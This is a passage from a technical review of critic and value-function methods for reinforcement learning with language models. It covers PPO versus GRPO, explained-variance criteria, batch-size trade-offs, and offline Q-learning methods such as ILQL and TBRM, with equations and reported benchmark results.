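Limited capacity does not seem to be the main reason critics are inaccurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on observed returns. They kept the policy fixed, so the correct values never changed. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size and repeated every setup with ten random seeds. The average error was much the same at every size, but the error varied sharply between seeds.

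One explanation comes from complexity theory. A standard critic computes a number from the text using a fixed number of layers. For some decision processes, computing the value is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision probably can't solve all such problems, even with wider layers. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each new token allows more computation.

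The theorem concerns specially constructed processes, so it doesn't establish that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are this hard to compute. The variation between seeds also points to optimisation failure. Every seed has the same limit on what the network can represent, so if some seeds do much better than others, the weaker runs failed to find a better value function that the same network could represent. Capacity may also limit the best runs.

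Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC (generative actor-critic), is a language model that writes a short analysis of the partial solution and then scores its chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. The critic first learns the format from analyses written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the outcome of the response and $\hat v$ is the score divided by 10. In expectation, this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true value.

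The ability to judge mathematics was not enough to make a critic accurate. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic given the same prompt. Without the information about the policy, the trained critic's error was 0.058.

The reasoning critics had lower errors than standard ones at every size, improved as they got larger, and varied much less between seeds. They also ranked possible next steps better:

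| Number of candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

On problems like those in training, reasoning reduced the squared error by 20%, from 0.067 to 0.053. Both errors include up to 0.016 of noise because the reference value for each state came from only 16 continuations. The reduction was larger on problems less like those in training: 52% on harder competition problems and 48% on science questions. This is useful in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps producing text unlike what the critic has seen.

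The effect on the policy was smaller. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks in its one training run. Three runs of VC-PPO, which pretrains a standard critic, averaged 50.9%, and the best reached 51.2%. Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC requires about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO.

GenAC mainly adds capacity by using more computation for each estimate. It also trains the critic to make one prediction per segment of about 120 tokens instead of one per token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

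*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that critics fail partly because of a different mismatch, between their representations and how the policy uses earlier text. In its experiment, a standard critic had negative explained variance, while a critic aligned with the policy's computation followed its target.

### Two small critics instead of one large one

Although size seems to matter little for a standard critic, a much smaller one did worse than a full-sized one in experiments by Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025, *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*). A critic with 0.6 billion parameters helped to train a policy with 8 billion, but the policy ended up less accurate.

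They then averaged the estimates of two small critics. Averaging reduces error only if the critics make different errors. If each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between their errors is $c$, the average has variance $\sigma^2(1+c)/2$, which is $\sigma^2/2$ if the errors are independent and $\sigma^2$ if they are identical. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they behaved almost identically and averaging helped little.

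AsyPPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, gives half of each prompt's responses to one critic and half to the other, so both critics train on every prompt but learn from different outcomes. With this split, the critics' estimates differed more, and their average trained a better policy. Liu and colleagues warn that if each critic were instead given different prompts, the estimates could diverge in unstable ways.

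AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between the critics. It skips policy updates at states where the critics agree most, on the grounds that there is little left to learn there, and stops encouraging randomness where they disagree most. The full method improved on standard PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies. It reduced peak memory use by 20%.

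This addresses a problem with the data, although each critic sees fewer outcomes than before. The evidence is the policy's accuracy and the disagreement between critics. The value estimates were not compared against sampled continuations, so it is unclear how much they improved. Averaging also can't restore variation that both critics miss. If both make flat predictions, their average is flat too, and their agreement at a state may only mean that they make the same error.

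### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

*Start Classifying* instead changes the critic's loss. It divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and trains the critic to predict a probability for each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, covering two or three bins. PPO then uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value estimate, and nothing else changes. The paper calls this HL-Gauss PPO, after HL-Gauss, an existing regression loss.

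With $\lambda=1$, the researchers checked both kinds of critic against 256 continuations from each of 7,680 partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The squared-error critic overestimated values where the policy was likely to fail and underestimated them where it was likely to succeed. Value flattening also pulls values towards the middle, but within one response rather than across all states. The new loss lowered the Brier score, a squared-error measure for probability forecasts, by 19.4% to 0.164.

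The improvement was largest for states with a success rate above zero but below one half, where the Brier score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. If such states made up more than about 23% of the sample, the new critic must have been worse on the rest.

*Start Classifying* also emphasises that the new critic's advantages were more symmetric. On AIME 2024, the average advantage with squared error was −0.60 in wrong responses and +0.23 in correct ones, compared with −0.47 and +0.46 with the new loss. However, symmetry is poor evidence of accuracy, and the comparison with sampled continuations is a better test. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would be perfectly symmetric, whereas at a state with an 80% success rate, an exact critic would give success an advantage of +0.2 and failure −0.8.

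The policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks depended on how the researchers built the target:

| What the critic predicts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One number, with squared error | 15.9% |
| Success or failure | 15.5% |
| 101 bins, with the target in one bin | 14.9% |
| 101 bins, with the target split between two bins | 17.6% |
| 101 bins, with a narrow bell curve as the target | 18.7% |

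The larger output layer can't explain the gain, because the version that puts the target in a single bin has the same layer and did worse than squared error. The limited output range can't explain it either, although *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found that bounding a critic's output helps even without bootstrapping. More smoothing didn't help, since bell curves about 1.3 and 2.7 times as wide gave 17.0% and 16.5%.

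With unlimited data and perfect training, every version in the table would predict essentially the same value, the probability of success. The new loss adds no outcomes and almost no parameters, so any gain comes from optimisation. One possible reason is that squared error sends each example's correction to the network's last hidden layer along a single direction, while the 101 outputs allow many directions. *Start Classifying* treats this as a partial explanation at most, because the single-bin version has the same advantage and still did poorly.

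## When is a critic better than an average of sampled rewards?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO and published the method in January 2025. According to Wei and colleagues, most open-source developers have since stopped using critics, citing the critics' memory use, added complexity and unreliable value estimates.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives another reason. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts its earlier text, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response. This is only partly right, because a critic has to predict the average reward over possible continuations, not the outcome of one response. If the model usually recovers from early mistakes, that average is nearly the same for all early states. A critic can then predict it easily, but is hardly more useful than a single average for the whole prompt.

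DeepSeek's experiment suggests that bootstrapping caused much of the gap between PPO and GRPO. On mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source PPO code, but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because it needs no critic and no tuning of $\lambda$.

### What GRPO gives up

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Suppose a response has a 0.8 chance of success until one wrong step cuts it to 0.1, and the response then fails. The table shows the advantages from GRPO (without dividing by the standard deviation) and from PPO with an exact critic.

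| Method | Tokens before the wrong step | The wrong step | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0, except −0.1 for the last |

GRPO's updates are right on average, because the harmless tokens also appear in successful responses and get credit there. But it takes many responses for the credit and blame to cancel. With $\lambda=1$, the critic removes blame only from the tokens after the mistake. Blaming only the mistake requires a lower $\lambda$, but then the critic's errors can bias the update.

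GRPO also needs several attempts at the same prompt. Murphy points out that this is easy for question answering but much harder in tasks with many turns, where the trainer has to reset the environment to the same starting state. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same score. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, all the attempts will be correct in about 43% of groups of eight.

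A critic can work with one response per prompt. Qi and colleagues compared their critic-based method with averaging rewards over groups of 16 responses, using the same total number of responses. The critic gave better results with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and similar results with the other. This comparison doesn't count the critic's computation and memory. Hou and colleagues also kept the number of responses equal, at 128 per batch. Their single-response method scored 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same rule for ignoring tokens. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method in training. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that they switched to PPO with a critic.

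It is less clear that training on one response per prompt requires a critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced their critic with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, had more success with the mean reward of the current batch, in which every response answers a different prompt. They compared 128 prompts with one response each against 32 prompts with four responses each, keeping the model, data and loss the same. The two versions ended within 0.5 points of each other. The batch average ignores differences in difficulty between prompts, but the single-response batch covers four times as many prompts.

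Their method depends on giving every response equal weight in the loss. When they gave every token equal weight instead, long failures outweighed short successes, and responses grew until 45% hit the length limit.

### When a critic reduces variance

Pan and colleagues derive a criterion for whether a critic helps at $\lambda=1$, where it serves only as a baseline. They write the return as $G=V(s)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the luck of the particular continuation, and the critic's estimate as $\hat V(s)=V(s)+\delta$, where $\delta$ is its error. Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $\sigma_\delta^2$ be the variances of these two terms, and let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance of the true values across states. The two possible advantages then have variances

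$$\operatorname{Var}(G-\hat V)=\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_\delta^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(G-\bar G)=\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_V^2,$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return, treated here as exact. The critic therefore gives the lower variance exactly when $\sigma_\delta^2<\sigma_V^2$. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, but putting them into the definition of explained variance gives

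$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_V^2}=\frac{\sigma_V^2-\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the critic reduces variance when the explained variance is positive and adds variance when it is negative.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so the variance of the reward is 0.25. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between states and 0.21 from luck. A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the variance of the advantage to 0.30, and its explained variance is −0.2. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the variance of the advantage is 0.22 and the explained variance is 0.12. A perfect critic would lower the variance of the advantage only to 0.21, the part that comes from luck.

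The derivation assumes that the critic's error is independent of the luck in the continuation. The assumption is reasonable for new responses, because the critic estimates their values before it trains on their outcomes, but it fails for responses the critic has already trained on. If the critic has memorised those outcomes, then $\delta=\varepsilon$ and the explained variance is 1, even though its estimates of the true values are as noisy as single outcomes.

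Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO (explained variance policy optimization), calculates the critic's explained variance separately for each prompt's group of responses. It uses the critic as the baseline if the explained variance is positive, and the group's average reward otherwise. Because the calculation is done within each group, a critic's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones doesn't raise its explained variance. A critic that predicts each prompt's success rate perfectly but gives every state of a response the same value has an explained variance of zero within each group.

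In theory, this rule always gives the lower of the two variances, but EVPO has to estimate the explained variance from one group of responses, and the estimate can have the wrong sign by chance. A critic can also be informative when its explained variance is negative. If its estimates are on the correct side of the average but three times too far from it, $\sigma_\delta^2$ is four times $\sigma_V^2$ and the explained variance is negative. Dividing those distances by three would make the estimates exact, but EVPO ignores them.

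### Tests of the criterion

Pan and colleagues first tested whether a worse critic harms the policy. They trained PPO on FrozenLake for 200 steps, then added random noise to every output of the critic and trained for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the critic's values averaged about 0.5 in absolute value. Performance fell with each increase in noise and collapsed at 10.

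This shows that noise in the critic can damage training, but it doesn't show that the boundary is at zero explained variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has several times the maximum variance of a reward between 0 and 1, so the explained variance must have been negative well before the collapse.

A second test supports the criterion more directly. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, PPO's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps, while policy gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low. Using the average reward instead of the critic for the first 50 steps made learning faster and steadier, as did training the critic for 200 steps before training the policy.

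They then compared the full method with PPO and GRPO on these two games, WebShop (where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description), and competition mathematics. The policies had 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
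| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The critic was most useful in the multi-turn tasks. EVPO also beat a refined version of each method on every task, although the margin in mathematics was only 3.1 points. Each figure is the best score during training on 32 test problems with 16 attempts each, so that margin could be due to chance. PPO and EVPO also trained for longer on Sokoban (500 steps) than GRPO did (400).

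EVPO mostly used the average reward early in training and relied on the critic more as it improved. On FrozenLake, this trend reversed after about 80 steps, when learning stalled. Pan and colleagues tried switching at explained variances of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. EVPO doesn't save memory, because it has to keep training the critic even when it uses the average reward.

### Why batch size matters

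The criterion accounts only for the noise from the critic's errors, but at lower values of $\lambda$ these errors also bias the gradient. Wei and colleagues used more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to study how the balance between noise and bias changes with batch size.

Let $g$ be the true policy gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from one response, and $\hat g_B$ the average of $B$ such estimates. The mean squared error of the batch gradient is

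$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g_B-g\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-g\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{B}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, and it doesn't depend on $B$. Luck is independent from one response to the next, so it averages out as $B$ grows, but the critic's errors are systematic. If the critic undervalues the habit of checking a calculation, every response that checks one gets too low an advantage, and averaging over more of these responses still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

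Common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so its length has little effect on the size of the update. Wei and colleagues therefore consider only its direction. The alignment $c$ of a gradient estimator $\hat g$ is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient, so $c=1$ means the two point the same way. The estimator's noise scale is $\nu=\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)/\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2$.

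Noise adds length to the batch gradient in random directions. The typical length is $\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, while the part that lies along the true gradient averages $c\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert$. Dividing the second by the first gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

As $B$ grows, this approaches $c$ and never exceeds it. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has $c=1$. Including a response in its own group's average reduces the magnitude of the expected gradient without changing its direction.

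Let $k=(c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$. If PPO has both lower alignment and lower noise, setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes it:

$$B^*=\frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-k}.$$

As an invented example, let PPO have $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and let GRPO have $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. Then $k=0.64$ and

$$B^*=\frac{0.64\times1{,}000-100}{1-0.64}=\frac{540}{0.36}=1{,}500.$$

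| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Relying less on the critic moves the crossover to larger batches. If PPO instead had $c=0.95$ and $\nu=200$, GRPO would need a batch of about 7,200 to overtake it. With no bias, PPO would stay ahead at every batch size as long as its noise was lower, but its lead would shrink towards zero as batches grew.

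Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, where about two million episodes gave a nearly exact reference gradient. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 0.015 for Pendulum, where the policy must swing up a pole and balance it. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint they compared after the start of training. PPO's noise was lower than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic usually reduced noise.

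A critic helps more on longer tasks. When a whole episode gets one reward, that reward multiplies the gradient terms of every action, and their random variation adds up. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic rose from 4 with 5 actions to 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200.

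### Results with language models

The language model experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model for mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model for terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to complete a job on a computer. The agent has up to 64 turns, and hidden tests grade the result. PPO used the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO, where a higher $\alpha$ means that PPO relies less on the critic. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

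| Task | Responses per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO loses its lead in both mathematics and the terminal tasks as batches grow, but it stays ahead up to larger batch sizes in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the variant with $\alpha=0.1$, which scored 46.9% at the largest batch size. Wei and colleagues didn't test this variant in the terminal tasks.

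The critic saved the most computation when batches were small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 responses per batch scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 H100-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even if all 50 hours were counted toward this one run, PPO would use less than half as much computation as GRPO. With 2,048 responses per batch, the scores were about equal and GRPO used 18–29% less computation than the two PPO variants.

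Every terminal run had 200 updates, so the runs with larger batches also saw more data. GRPO with small batches might have caught up if given more updates, but the experiments didn't test this. The experiments also used the same policy learning rate at every batch size.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting. Their error bars reflect eight evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The mathematics results come from three runs per setting. Wei and colleagues measured gradient directions against an exact reference only in the control tasks, so the explanation for the language model results is less certain than the results.

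The critics also had information that the policy didn't. In mathematics they received the reference answer and a worked solution, and in the terminal tasks they received the grading tests and the intended final state of the computer. Using an ordinary critic without this information changed validation accuracy in mathematics by at most 0.9 points at every batch size tested, even though the ordinary critic explained only 53% of the variance in the outcome at the last token of a response, compared with 97% for the critic given the answer. Wei and colleagues report no such comparison for the terminal tasks, where the critic's advantage over GRPO was largest.

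## Can a language model be trained by Q-learning on stored data?

Many organisations hold large amounts of text with some record of how well it worked, such as customer service chats that did or didn't solve the problem. In principle, Q-learning could use this text to train a policy that does better than the people or models who wrote it, without generating any new responses, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Offline Q-learning with a language model combines all three parts of the deadly triad. DQN did too, but it kept playing during training, so it eventually tried the actions it overrated and could correct its estimates. A model trained only on stored text can't correct its estimates this way because it never tries the actions it overrates.

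### Values for tokens that nobody wrote

Suppose the stored answers to 17 × 24 include "408", with a reward of 1, and "413", with a reward of 0. After "41", the data contain only the digit "3", but the network also outputs estimates for the other digits. Suppose its estimate for "7" happens to be 1.3, the highest of them. Q-learning then uses 1.3 as the target for writing "1" after "4". The estimate for writing "0" there is correctly 1, so after the update the policy is more likely to write "1", which can't lead to the right answer. In the next round of updates, 1.3 also becomes the target for writing "4" after the prompt.

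Scott Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem extrapolation error in 2019. Their batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum only over actions that are plausible given the data. The restriction matters a great deal for text because the data usually contain only one of the many possible tokens after a given prefix.

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the estimates of unseen actions instead. For tokens, the extra loss can take the form

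$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the stored token and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, let the estimate be 1.3 for "7" and 0 for the other nine digits. The penalty pushes "7" down with a strength of $0.29\alpha$ and each of the other unseen digits with $0.08\alpha$. It also pushes the stored digit "3" up, but the TD loss holds that estimate near its target. Nothing holds up the estimate for "7", so it keeps falling.

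Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that this penalty is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It therefore takes almost no compute. But if $\alpha$ is too large, the network learns which tokens are common in the data rather than which ones lead to reward.

Implicit Q-learning, published by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, keeps unseen actions out of the targets altogether. It trains a state value $V(s)$ on the action values of stored actions, using a lopsided squared error called an expectile loss:

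$$L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\(1-\tau)u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average of the stored action values. A higher $\tau$ penalises $V$ more for being too low, which moves it towards the highest of those values. If a fifth of the stored actions have a value of 1 and the rest have 0, $V$ is 0.2 at $\tau=0.5$, 0.69 at $\tau=0.9$ and 0.96 at $\tau=0.99$. The target for $Q$ is $r+\gamma V(s')$, which doesn't include a maximum over the vocabulary.

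The method works less well for text because the same prefix rarely occurs twice. The network has to pool similar prefixes, so a high $\tau$ also picks up differences between them. If some prefixes come from easier problems, $V$ will be too high for the harder ones.

### Implicit Language Q-Learning

Snell and colleagues combined the expectile loss and the conservative penalty in Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). It uses three copies of GPT-2 small, a language model that was already modest in 2022. The first copy learns to imitate the stored text, and its token probabilities are $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The second has two output layers for $Q$ and one for $V$. The third is a slow-moving copy of the second, and the lower of its two $Q$ estimates, $\hat Q$, serves as the target for $V$. The loss at each token is

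$$\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2+L_\tau\big(\hat Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)+\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

ILQL trains no separate policy. When it generates text, it adjusts the imitation model's probabilities with the estimated advantage:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

With $\eta=4$, a token with an advantage of 0.5 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with an advantage of zero. ILQL needs the penalty because decoding uses $Q$ even for tokens that never appeared in the data. The targets ignore these tokens, but the imitation model gives some probability to almost every token.

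The main test was a game in which the model asks questions about a hidden image and loses one point each turn until another system can identify the image from the answers. In one version, Snell and colleagues also deducted two points whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". A stricter version also penalised replies such as "I can't tell". The people who wrote the stored dialogues had no reason to avoid questions that led to these answers, so models that imitated them scored badly.

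| Method | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the data | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best dialogues | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Values of the data, without maximising | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The third method estimates how well whoever produced the data would do from that point on, then favours the tokens with the highest estimates. It achieves 94% of ILQL's improvement over plain imitation in the first column and 88% in the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from having value estimates at all, and the maximisation inside the targets added comparatively little. When there was no penalty, the stored questions were already close to optimal, and ILQL scored about the same as imitation.

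Snell and colleagues report instability in the form of sensitivity to training settings, not estimates that grow without limit. They also tried the usual way of turning values into a policy, which trains a model to imitate the data with more weight on high-advantage tokens. Its best score of −5.96 was not far behind that of ILQL's decoding rule, but its scores had a standard deviation of 2.82 across settings, compared with 0.46 for ILQL's rule. They suspect the weights made the gradients noisy. A token-level version of conservative Q-learning had a best score of −7.32 and a standard deviation of 1.98.

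### When is there anything to gain from maximising?

Snell and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate the case for Q-learning on stored data. Suppose that most reviews beginning "The movie was" are positive and most beginning "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive reviews also begin with "wasn't". A method that averages over the data avoids "wasn't". Q-learning values each beginning by its best known continuation, so it can find the exceptional reviews. On Wordle games built with this structure, ILQL preferred the risky branch, while the averaging method preferred the safe one. ILQL also did better on real Wordle games collected from Twitter, but by a smaller margin.

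Q-learning also has an advantage in tasks where different paths meet. If one stored path reaches a room efficiently and another leaves it efficiently, Q-learning can combine those two parts. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this rarely helps with text, because the possible replies form a tree. Two replies that start differently never reach the same state, since the state contains every earlier word. The best path that exact Q-learning can find in the data is therefore the best stored reply, and selecting good replies to imitate finds it too. A network may still combine parts of different replies by treating similar prefixes alike, but this relies on the kind of generalisation that causes extrapolation error.

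One study tested ILQL on customer service conversations, with a reward of 1 if a reply was close enough in meaning to what the human agent wrote. It used ILQL only to choose among replies from an ordinary model, because ILQL was better at ranking replies than writing them. On one dataset, the chosen replies earned the reward 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a model that had imitated only high-reward replies. On another, ILQL scored 43.9% and a model trained to produce text for a requested reward scored 44.2%. Increasing the penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities helped ILQL at first and then hurt it, as expected from a penalty that competes with the reward.

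Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argue that Q-learning has disappointed on large language models for two reasons. The targets keep moving, which makes regression unstable in large networks, and a new output layer for values discards the probabilities that the model learned in pretraining. Their method keeps the original output layer and the usual next-token loss, but gives each stored token a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 equal to its estimated value. The leftover weight, $1-w$, goes to the rest of the vocabulary in equal parts. The network then learns a probability of roughly

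$$p(a\mid s)\approx w(s,a)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s).$$

A token with a value of 0.5 that appears 30% of the time gets a probability of about 0.15. Dividing this probability by 0.3 recovers the value. The weight for the previous token is its reward plus the discounted maximum of these ratios at the next state.

Hong and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and total rewards of at most 1, the learned probability lies between $\pi_{\text{data}}Q^*$ and $Q^*$ for tokens whose value isn't negligible, where $Q^*$ is the value under the best possible policy. Underestimates are safer here than overestimates.

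However, the division can bring back extrapolation error. If half the weight is left over and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least about 0.00001. A token that has a probability of one in a billion under the imitation model would then have a ratio of 10,000, although no true value exceeds 1. The maximum must therefore exclude tokens that are very rare in the data.

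### Agents that revisit the same situations

Agents that operate websites or phones may have more to gain from Q-learning, because they can reach the same page by different routes and their tasks take many steps. *Digi-Q* (2025) trains a critic on stored records of an agent controlling Android devices. It first fine-tunes a vision-language model so that its internal features reflect the effects of actions, then trains the critic on those features with TD learning. To improve the policy, it uses the critic to pick the best of several proposed actions, so it takes the maximum over a few plausible candidates instead of everything the model could write.

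*Digi-Q* uses this critic only close to the data it was trained on. According to the paper, using it while the agent continues to learn online would require making the critic more robust as the policy drifts from the one that collected the data.

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) computes the training targets without using the network's estimates. The agent first learns to imitate expert records, then explores each task along several branches, which form a tree with real rewards at the ends. The target for each step is its reward plus the discounted value of the best step explored after it. A network learns to predict these targets by ordinary regression only after they are all fixed. At test time, this network scores the agent's possible next actions.

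Every label comes from a reward the agent received, so the network's errors can't compound through its training labels. The labels are optimistic in another way. If one explored continuation out of ten succeeds, the step gets the full discounted value of that success, even though the agent would usually fail from there. To save computation, Lin and colleagues branch only in the first few steps of a task and stop expanding branches that end with zero reward. This method also needs an environment the agent can explore, so stored data alone isn't enough.

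Yang and colleagues describe two further approaches in their survey. ShiQ trains the language model itself and uses several steps of reward in each target, while Q♯ freezes the language model and adds a separate network's value estimates to the model's outputs during generation. They find that such methods are still rare. Off-policy critics of the kind common in robot control remain untested for language models, partly because existing versions for discrete actions assume far fewer actions than the 32,000 to 150,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary.

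### One equation for the whole response

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, avoid both the separate critic and the moving targets. Their method, TBRM, adapts Baird's residual-gradient idea to language models. It maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big],$$

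where $y$ is a complete response to a given prompt and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A language model outputs a number called a logit for each possible next token, and converts these numbers to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For the objective above, the best policy has the same form, with action values in place of logits. TBRM therefore reads the model's logits as action values:

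$$Q(s,a)=\text{logit}(s,a),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises $V$ by that number. The logits can therefore represent a value as well as a policy, with no extra output layer.

If the values are right, the following holds at every token:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\frac{r_t}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_{t+1}).$$

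The difference between the two sides is the residual. Replacing $Q$ with $V+\log\pi$ turns it into

$$V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})+\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\frac{r_t}{\beta}.$$

Now add up the residuals over the whole response. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in GAE at $\lambda=1$, and the value after the last token is zero. TBRM squares what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}(y)=\Big(V(s_1)+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

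This needs only the final reward and one response per prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a right one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.73, and $V(s_1)$ is 0.62. For the right answer, the log of 0.73/0.5 is 0.38, and adding 0.62 gives the reward of 1. For the wrong answer, the log of 0.27/0.5 is −0.62, and adding 0.62 gives the reward of 0. The loss is therefore zero for both answers, whichever policy generated them.

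Errors at different tokens could cancel within a single response. But if the errors sum to zero for every possible response, the model gives every complete response the right probability, so its token probabilities must be right too.

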